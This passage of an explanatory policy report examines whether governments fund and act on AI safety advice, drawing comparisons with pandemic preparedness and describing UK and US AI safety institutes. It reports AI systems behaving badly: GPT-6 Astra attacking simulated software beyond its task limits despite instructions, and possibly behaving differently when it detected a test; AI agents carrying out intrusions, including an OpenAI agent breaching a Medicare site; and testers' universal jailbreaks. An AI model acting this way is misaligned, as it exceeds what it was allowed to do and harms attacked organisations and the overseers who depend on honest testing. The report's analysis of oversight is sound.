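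On this reading, it is too early to judge the UN panel. Even Britain's unusually quick decision took eight months to get from the IPCC's report to law, and only five months passed between the UN panel's preliminary report and early December 2026.

Sceptics can cite the same history. Nearly every country joined the climate convention, yet by 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990. Governments agreed on the science long before they agreed to expensive action, and many missed their own targets. Endorsing a report requires almost nothing of a government and can look like progress.

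Guterres's remark that governments can no longer claim ignorance suggests one way a report might change their behaviour. But the UN panel's report went to every government at once, and no minister had to sign a reply. After an accident, each government could say that the warning was general and that someone else should have acted on it.

No government decision between July and early December 2026 is publicly documented as being based on either the UN panel's report or the International AI Safety Report. Governments did act on AI risk in those months. California appointed its second expert panel and the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but both were responding to a series of incidents involving AI systems. Officials may have used the reports without saying so.

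The sceptical reading therefore fits the first five months better, though the record is short and the panel had not asked governments for anything specific. In the clearest successes, in Britain and California, a national or state body turned general findings into a proposal that its own government could adopt, and that government was already willing to listen. Many countries lack the capacity to do this for AI. The UN panel cites an estimate that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

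## Whether money and preparedness follow advice

Acting on a warning usually takes money for staff, computers and exercises, so an advisory body has to persuade a chain of people who control money. The global fund for AI that the UN advisory body recommended still had no agreed amount in July 2026, almost two years later.

### How a recommendation gets into a budget

In the United States, a recommendation that costs money normally goes through five stages:

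1. The advisers, or someone on their behalf, work out what it would cost each year.
2. A department takes it on and ranks it above other things it wants.
3. The President includes it in the annual budget request. Departments start work on a request more than a year before the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so late advice has to wait for the next one.
4. Congress authorises the programme, meaning that it passes a law permitting the programme and often setting a maximum amount.
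5. Congress appropriates the money in a separate decision. Until it does, the department has permission to act but nothing to spend.

Congress can skip some of these stages, for instance by funding something the President never requested. But a recommendation that had to pass all five, with a 70% chance at each, would have only a 17% chance of being funded.

Large promises often fail at the fifth stage. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 shows the difference between appropriating money and only authorising it. The act immediately appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly for a programme that Congress had authorised in January 2021. But it only authorised about $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science. In fiscal 2024, the NSF was authorised to receive $15.6 billion, and Congress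 gave it $9.1 billion.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had asked for $15 billion in grants for chip factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion. Congress probably provided the money because a chip shortage had halted car plants and the companies that stood to receive the grants lobbied hard for them, not because the commission had asked for it. Academic AI research had weaker lobbyists and no comparable shortage to justify funding it.

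### The $32 billion target

The commission did most of the first stage's work itself. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to its 2021 final report, gives an amount and a responsible department for each proposal, though it calls all the amounts initial estimates. In the most ambitious proposal, the commission wanted $2 billion for non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

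NSCAI's chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation* explains that the proposed funding would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a budget of $41 billion in 2020, having grown by about a third over the previous decade. The government spent just under $1 billion on non-defence AI research that year, so the commission was asking for more than a thirtyfold increase in six years.

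The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body that coordinates research policy, reports what agencies actually spend. The table's 2023 figures come from NSTC's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), and those for later years from its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Both reports include military research, so the table excludes spending by the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA. The 2022 figure is an estimate based on the $2.9 billion total published by NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, assuming that defence made up 21% of it, as in 2023.

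| Fiscal year | Commission's target | AI research outside the Defense Department | Shortfall | Share of target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | About $2.3 billion | None | 0% |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 38% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | $4.9 billion | 61% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) | $12.7 billion | 79% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) | $29.8 billion | 93% |

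The government probably met the first target, but that target was low. President Trump had already requested $1.5 billion for 2021 before the commission finished its report. Over the next three years, agencies spent $8.9 billion of the $28 billion the commission wanted, or 32%. The 2026 figure is only a request, but if Congress had kept spending at the 2025 level, it would still have fallen 90% short of the 2026 target.

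These totals are less exact than they look. The NSTC's figure for all AI research in 2024, including defence, rose from $3.0 billion to $3.9 billion between its two reports, so part of the apparent growth after 2023 may come from a change in what agencies count. An error of that size affects estimates of growth, but spending would still have missed the target. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise concludes that spending fell far short, and doubts that the original goal is still feasible.

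One weakness was at the second stage, because nobody was responsible for the whole $32 billion. The commission assigned it to "multiple agencies", so no department head could put the full amount in a budget request or defend it against cuts. One of those agencies, the National Technology Foundation, did not yet exist. The commission wanted it to have $20 billion of its own by 2026, for AI and other technologies, but Congress never created it. Doubling the funding every year also left most of the spending to politicians who had not agreed to it, since the last year alone accounted for more than half of the five-year total.

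Clear ownership didn't secure full funding either. The commission asked for $200 million a year from 2022 to 2024 to triple the number of AI research institutes in the NSF's network. The network grew from seven institutes when the commission wrote to 25 by May 2023, exceeding the target. But the agencies that fund it put in about $265 million over the three years, 44% of what the commission had asked for. The NSF had also been planning eight more institutes before the final report came out, so the advice can't account for all of the growth.

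### A request is not an appropriation

The 2026 budget shows how far apart the third and fifth stages can be. In May 2025, Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the President wanted to cut the NSF by 55.8% but maintain funding for AI and quantum technology. A year later, the NSTC put the request for AI research across all agencies, including defence, at $2.8 billion, a third less than the estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. The request would have cut programmes mainly about AI by 22% and AI work inside other programmes, such as medical data analysis, by 46%. The NSTC explains that agencies tend to spend more on priority areas than they request, and were also looking for savings.

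Congress did not follow the request closely. The request would have cut the NIH's computing research by 41%, but lawmakers raised the NIH's overall research funding by 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Defence research funding rose by 3%. Final spending on AI research in 2026 is therefore likely to be higher than the table suggests, though far below $32 billion.

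The 2027 request has a similar mixture of priorities. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to non-defence research. Supercomputers can help people test AI systems, but only if somebody sets aside time and staff for it.

### Money for safety testing

The commission asked for little money for safety, so a government that followed its advice in full would still have spent very little on testing. Its table lists $25 million a year for an AI testbed at NIST, $21.5 million for officials responsible for the proper use of AI in security agencies, and $1.2 million for independent testing centres. The total is $47.7 million, about 2% of what the commission wanted for non-defence AI research in the first year.

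President Biden's 2025 budget request would have doubled funding for NIST's main AI programmes, from $41.3 million to $84.8 million. Congress funded most of the government that year by extending the previous year's levels, and NIST ended up with an estimated $47.1 million. It received only $5.8 million of the $43.5 million increase, or 13%, even though the proposal had a specified cost, a responsible agency and the President's support.

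The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, NIST's testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. CAISSI's whole budget is less than half of what the commission wanted in 2021 for a single testbed. CSIS puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, over 10,000 times CAISSI's budget.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT became public, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the British institute, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. The government did not wait for a disaster or a commission's report. A head of government who wants to act can go through all the stages in weeks, at least for a sum this small.

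In the United States, OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, urged policymakers in 2026 to give the centre more funding and support. Industry opposition, the usual explanation for failed safety advice, therefore doesn't fully account for the centre's small budget.

### After the AI agent intrusions of 2026

Advice had not brought new funding in the United States, and so far the cyberattacks that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026 do not seem to have done so either. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its results, but its allocation was still $10 million in November. President Trump's voluntary pact with the companies, his commissioned report on risks and his new Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, did not come with a public budget for testing.

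This is partly due to the budget calendar. The President had sent Congress his 2027 budget request in April, before the attacks, and the next one was not due until early 2027. But Congress can act much faster. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked for $2.5 billion to respond to COVID-19, and eleven days later President Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion. By then the virus had killed more than 3,000 people and share prices were falling. The agents' attacks caused alarm but no comparable deaths or losses, and lawmakers could hope that the companies would pay for the remedy.

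Companies may be spending more on outside evaluators, whose work the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted. That spending could improve testing without public money. But as the Associated Press points out, a company can limit what those evaluators see or stop using them.

### What COVID-19 revealed about earlier advice

Pandemics are a better test than AI because the disaster advisers warned about has happened. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018, published its first report in September 2019. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It asked heads of government to spend more on preparedness, donors to pay for it in the poorest countries, and everyone to plan specifically for a lethal respiratory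 pathogen. It set a deadline of September 2020 for its progress indicators.

COVID-19 appeared about three months after the report. The Board counted 59 countries that had written national plans for health security, but none had fully funded them. The countries had already estimated costs and named the ministries responsible, so the advice had mostly stalled at the same stage as the American AI proposals, after a plan was agreed but before it was funded.

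No government could have put the 2019 report's recommendations into a budget in three months, let alone trained the staff, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the report. The warnings that came years earlier are a fairer test of whether preparedness follows advice.

In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with one. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully implemented eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

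The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, also criticised how ministers obtained and used expert advice. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it. The advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views and were prone to groupthink. The government largely chose the questions they answered, and most of these assumed influenza.

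That finding complicates the sceptics' complaint that governments ignore advisers, because ministers and advisers agreed on which threat to prepare for, and both took too narrow a view. The Inquiry recommended using "red teams", outsiders whose job is to challenge the plan, and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. After Cygnus, the next exercise on that scale took place nine years later, in autumn 2025.

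### Whether money follows disasters

COVID-19 led to more funding for preparedness, but the funding was short-lived and didn't meet the need. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank that September, raised about $2 billion in its first phase. In 2024 it sought at least another $2 billion, and by the end of October donors had pledged just under half of that. The two rounds together came to about $3 billion, partly in pledges rather than payments, which would cover the estimated gap for three and a half months.

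Voters may be one reason governments don't follow advice to spend on preparedness. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the party in power for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who follows advice to prepare therefore spends money and gets little credit, especially if the preparation works and nothing happens.

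But money does sometimes follow warnings. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Congress provided $6.1 billion over the next eight months. Bird flu had killed a few dozen people in Asia and nobody in the United States. Bush had just faced severe criticism over Hurricane Katrina, and that disaster probably helped secure the money. The British taskforce of 2023 is a clearer example, but it cost far less.

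A small disaster can lead a government to prepare for a larger one. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then changed its laws on contact tracing and allowed new tests to be approved quickly in an emergency. South Korea was testing widely for COVID-19 within weeks of its first case, while Britain and the United States were short of tests. The politics of AI do not rule out a similar response to the agents' attacks, but the United States had not made one by November 2026.

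The largest sums come after disasters, and they come fastest, but warnings can also bring smaller sums when a leader already wants to act or a recent embarrassment has made inaction look dangerous.

### Paying for the wrong event

More money does not always make a country better prepared. Britain had spent heavily on a stockpile of protective equipment for an influenza pandemic. In June 2019 an expert committee advised the government to add gowns, but the stockpile still had none when COVID-19 arrived, and hospitals ran short. Anyone measuring preparedness by spending alone would have counted the stockpile as a success.

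Some money was arranged in advance but arrived too late. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank created an insurance scheme to get cash to poor countries during an outbreak. It could pay only after the outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and had killed enough people in enough countries. It paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in late April 2020, when the virus had already spread almost everywhere.

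Scores can mislead in the same way. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 rated 195 countries on preparedness and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both later had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. The index mainly measured plans, laws and laboratories, and could not measure whether leaders would use them well.

Other spending helped against a threat nobody had identified. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations launched in 2017 after Ebola, was paying Oxford University to develop a MERS vaccine. The Oxford researchers used the same method to make a COVID-19 vaccine within a year.

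A planner therefore has to decide how much to prepare for one particular scenario. Suppose a specialised plan would cut the damage by 60% if the expected event happened and by 5% if something else did, while a general plan would cut it by 30% either way. The specialised plan is better only if the expected event has more than about a 45% chance of being the one that happens. Few people who advise on AI would claim to be that confident about which kind of accident will come first.

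After the attacks of 2026, governments that find money for AI safety are likely to spend it on defending computer networks against AI agents. That is sensible, because such attacks may get worse. But those defences would do little against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, just as a stockpile for influenza did little for nurses who needed gowns. Staff who can test any new model, a channel for reporting incidents of every kind, and officials who have practised making decisions together would help in more of the possible cases.

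Exercises would also show whether the money had improved preparedness, as long as the planners don't choose the scenario. Cygnus exposed weaknesses even though it tested the threat that Britain had prepared for. A surprise exercise on a different threat would have been harder to pass and might have revealed the missing gowns.

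## Government safety institutes: access, independence and survival

Like a surprise exercise, a test of an AI model can reveal weaknesses that written plans conceal. But the British and American safety institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Defenders of the institutes argue that this arrangement helps, because developers share more with an institute that cannot punish them than they would with a regulator.

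A developer that submits a model gets free testing by specialists and can tell customers that a government has examined it, but it also risks a bad finding. Suppose the benefits are worth 3 units, and there is a 20% chance of a serious finding that would set the developer back 5 units in repairs and embarrassment. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the developer submits the model. If the tester could add a fine of 25 units, the expected loss would rise to 6 units and the developer would not submit it.

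A law can also penalise refusal to be tested. If the penalty were 10 units, the developer would submit the model even to a tester that could fine it, because an expected net loss of 3 is better than a loss of 10. A penalty for refusal therefore encourages the openness that fines for test findings discourage, although a reluctant developer may hand over as little as the law allows.

### How the institutes obtain models

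The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on voluntary cooperation since 2023. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that the institute evaluated 16 models that year and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute also tests models already on the market.

The US centre, now called CAISSI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway also wants independent researchers to examine privacy and the reliability of information.

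Both institutes have tested models with safeguards removed, which ordinary customers cannot do. But neither can veto a release. The developer chooses which models to submit and when to sell them. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

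### Findings that led to a fix

In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way around the safeguards on one of its models, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

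Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, and their own staff might have found the flaws later. Still, OpenAI fixed its flaws so quickly that it had probably left them alone only because it did not know about them. The government testers seem at least to have gotten those flaws fixed sooner.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a broader claim in a December 2025 announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. He said that the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. The institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, but they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, for a later generation of models. That fits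 the minister's claim, but developers also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and the testers could still get past those of every system they tried.

In 2026 the US government used export controls, a power that neither institute has, to get a developer to change its safeguards. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners reported ways of defeating the controls on its newest system, and how the administration responded in June by temporarily restricting foreigners' access. According to a headline listed with ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the dispute ended with Anthropic tightening its safeguards and offering the US government wider early access. In this case the threat of losing sales made a developer more open, which is the opposite of what the institutes' defenders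 would predict.

### Tests that did not decide a release

The institutes' findings have had less visible effect on whether and when companies release models. The table gives the main cases from 2026.

| Model | Who tested it | Result | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK institute, April and May | A newer version completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks | Anthropic had already decided against a general release |
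| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, but not the UK institute | METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low | Released to approved users on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute, before release | Unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | Released in early September, before the result was public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Did not meet the company's safety standards | OpenAI cancelled the release |
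| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK institute, on a pre-release version | Broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts | On sale for two weeks before the result was public |

In April, Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. Some people suspected a marketing trick, so the UK institute's independent finding that the model was a step up on its predecessors was useful. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI's abilities in cyber tasks took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months.

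The test of GPT-6 Astra measured whether the model stayed within the limits of its task, as well as its skill. It attacked simulated software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. The testers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

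The institute published these results in late September, several weeks after the release. OpenAI may have seen them earlier and strengthened its safeguards in response, but neither side has said so publicly. The release also does not prove that OpenAI ignored the institute, because the public version had filters that the tested version lacked. The London law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later in September based on its own tests.

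In December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's simulated company network, Zero Energy, at the first attempt. The institute's staff had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had estimated that AI's abilities in such tasks double every 4.7 months. If that was right, they roughly doubled while the staff were building the test. An institute that misses even one generation of models can therefore fall badly behind.

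The result does not mean that the model could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's own caveats: the model's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a network configuration error made the model's start easier than the testers had intended.

The finding reached people who could act on it. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw it before he called for limits on AI on 30 November, the day before the finding was published. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, urged them to reassess their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter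 Haigh, who conceded that none of the advice was new but said the urgency was. The institute could not keep the model off the market, but it could help warn organisations that might be attacked with such models.

### The model Britain did not get

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute is the best test of the claim that safety institutes get access to models because they lack power. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported in September that Anthropic had not let the institute test the model before release, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute was as powerless as it had been in April, so its lack of power cannot have been enough to get it access.

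Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro asked. British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The June export control makes that plausible, because Anthropic had just had to win back permission to serve foreigners and had good reason to be careful about giving a foreign government its least restricted model. The institute had also recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier Anthropic model. No public evidence links that publication to the decision, though Anthropic may have resented the publicity.

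The institute could still test a version of the model as a customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the release, explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is on general sale. By testing Fable 5.1, the institute would learn more about how well the safeguards worked than about what the model could do without them.

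### Whether the power to fine brings more information

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine a developer that refuses to supply documents or allow an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can learn facts that a test of a finished model would miss by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about losses of control. Fladgate cites an Axios report that the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents. Without a duty to report, governments may hear of such incidents late. An OpenAI agent broke into a website for Australian Medicare statistics in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

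Neither the companies' answers to the AI Office nor any evaluation by the Office itself had become public by early December, so it is unknown whether the Office has learned more than the UK institute. The public has learned more from the UK institute. The two also collect different kinds of information. A company can answer a written question truthfully without knowing what its model can do, whereas an experiment can produce a result nobody expected, as Zero Energy did.

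The power to fine developers does not give a body the skill to run such experiments. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to work with Britain and Canada on evaluating models. She also said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Even a body that can fine developers wants their cooperation. Four months is too short a time to tell whether the threat of a fine has made them more guarded.

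### Three names and no permanent head

The US centre has survived a change of president partly because its convenor could give it a new purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its main tasks stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST, the centre's parent agency, to evaluate the safety of models. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he wanted NIST to return to measurement and technical standards. The centre continued testing despite his criticism.

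The White House's attitude changed several times in 2026. In April it forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. In May President Trump planned to sign an order asking developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, emphasises that the draft was mild, being voluntary and without licences or penalties. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief AI adviser, passed on the industry's objections by telephone, and Trump called off the signing on 21 May. He complained that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

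Trump signed a different order in June, with a voluntary period of up to 30 days. Some influence shifted from the centre to security officials. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The White House had also made the centre take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

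The centre's next head resigned after a few months. The director of NIST was filling in as head in November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre's informal link to the White House.

Critics see political control in these events and fear that the White House will soften or hide findings that embarrass technology companies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which justifies secrecy and gives less weight to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Journal reported that some officials had attributed the April dismissal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which suggests that the choice of a director depended on more than technical skill.

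Alternatively, a small office may finally have gained the President's attention, which could bring it money and get its warnings heard. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help a criminal.

Events so far fit the first reading better. The June order gave agencies 30 or 60 days for many of their tasks, yet the centre was still not publishing in November. It had become more prominent but had no permanent head and no publicly known increase in its budget. The security argument can justify leaving out dangerous details, but it does not explain why the centre could not publish a summary, as its British counterpart does.

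By 27 August, however, the centre had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3, made jointly with the UK institute, according to the Wilson Center. These reports describe weaknesses in Chinese models, while the results of tests on unreleased American models stay private. This difference may reflect the terms on which American developers share their models as much as political preference.

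Britain shows that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), and his office published it that afternoon.

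But in both the Wilson Center's American list and Burnham's letter, politicians had a say in what the public saw. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that the Prime Minister asked for the letter's publication. A prime minister who disliked its message could have withheld it. The British government, like the US government, has also changed its institute's emphasis. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, a change that AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the industry, linked to closer work with the defence ministry.

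### Evaluators whom the companies admit

Private evaluators now have more access than the government institutes are publicly known to have. In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR researchers work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's offer to provide source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

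None of these evaluators can fine a developer, so their access supports the claim that developers are more open with bodies that have no power over them. But Anthropic and OpenAI made their offers after a summer of alarming incidents and amid calls for regulation. They stood to benefit from showing that outsiders could check them, and might also have been worse off if a government had decided to do the checking instead.

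OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is an example of the conditions a developer places on access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can tell readers how the removals affect the conclusions. They can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

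These terms are good by the field's standards, since a reader will at least know that something is missing. In thezvi's view, they still fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he endorsed access equal to an employee's. The company also chooses the evaluator and can decline to renew the agreement.

Jefferson Public Radio reported that the "soft pressure" METR's Rif Saurous described to California's Senate comes from evaluators' need for developers to keep working with them. Even if nobody threatens it, an organisation that depends on access may ask a less awkward question or use gentler wording, without falsifying anything. METR also receives free computing credits from companies it works with, according to Hatheway.

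Despite the pressure, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was METR's full opinion or whether it softened its criticism to avoid a rupture with Anthropic. That is a good reason for the state to consider assigning evaluators itself instead of leaving the choice to the developer, as California's expert panel proposed.

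Developers' own staff may also feel pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but if other employees believe it, they will tell evaluators less, whatever access the contract provides.

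Size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects to Anthropic's comparison between its embedded researchers and bank examiners. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people will struggle just to read a developer's internal documents. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners can insist on seeing a bank's records, so banking shows that an inspector with power can have deep access too.

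### What would have protected the institutes

More secure funding would have reduced the institutes' access little, if at all, and might have increased it, because developers get more from skilled testers than from a token inspection. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, puts the UK institute's technical staff at over a hundred, far more than a centre with a small fraction of its budget could employ. But money would not have stopped the White House from dismissing the American director or halting his successors' reports.

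A statute would have made the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it might not have protected the centre's leaders from removal. The law allows a president to remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet Trump removed the board's vice-chairman in May 2025 without publicly giving such a reason. The National AI Advisory Committee was also established by statute, and it has apparently stopped meeting. A statute protects an institute best when Congress is willing to defend the institute, as it did for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

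The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September 2026 that the institute be established in law. That would protect its existence, but it would have guaranteed access to Mythos 5.1 only if the law also required developers to submit their models. Anthropic could have responded to such a requirement by delaying the model's British launch. If American export rules had barred Anthropic from sharing the model, British law could not have overridden them. A legal requirement might also reduce the informal help the institute gets now, such as early versions of models and conversations with engineers, because companies' lawyers would want to control everything they handed over.

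A right to publish would have been the most useful protection for the US centre. Officials could not legally have ordered it to withhold reports, and if they had done so anyway, the missing reports would have been evidence that the law had been broken. Developers might respond by sharing less, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI let the UK institute test GPT-6.2 Astra even though the institute had published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic withheld a model after the institute had written about misbehaviour by that model's predecessor. A right to publish conclusions, with a short delay for fixes and an exception for trade secrets and dangerous details, would probably reduce access less than a right to publish everything. Apollo's terms are already close to this narrower right.

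Australia is considering combining access with enforcement. In November 2026, after the Medicare incident, its government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise frontier developers for refusing independent evaluation or failing to report incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would do the testing. In the example at the start of this section, a developer would then lose 10 units by refusing a test, but still only 5 from a serious finding.

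That works only if the regulator cannot punish a company for what the institute finds. US law similarly protects accident investigations by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Australia has not published a bill, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, notes that the announcement does not mention limits on how officials may use what companies disclose in incident reports. Complete protection would also have a drawback, because a developer could reveal a serious danger to the institute and then release the model anyway.
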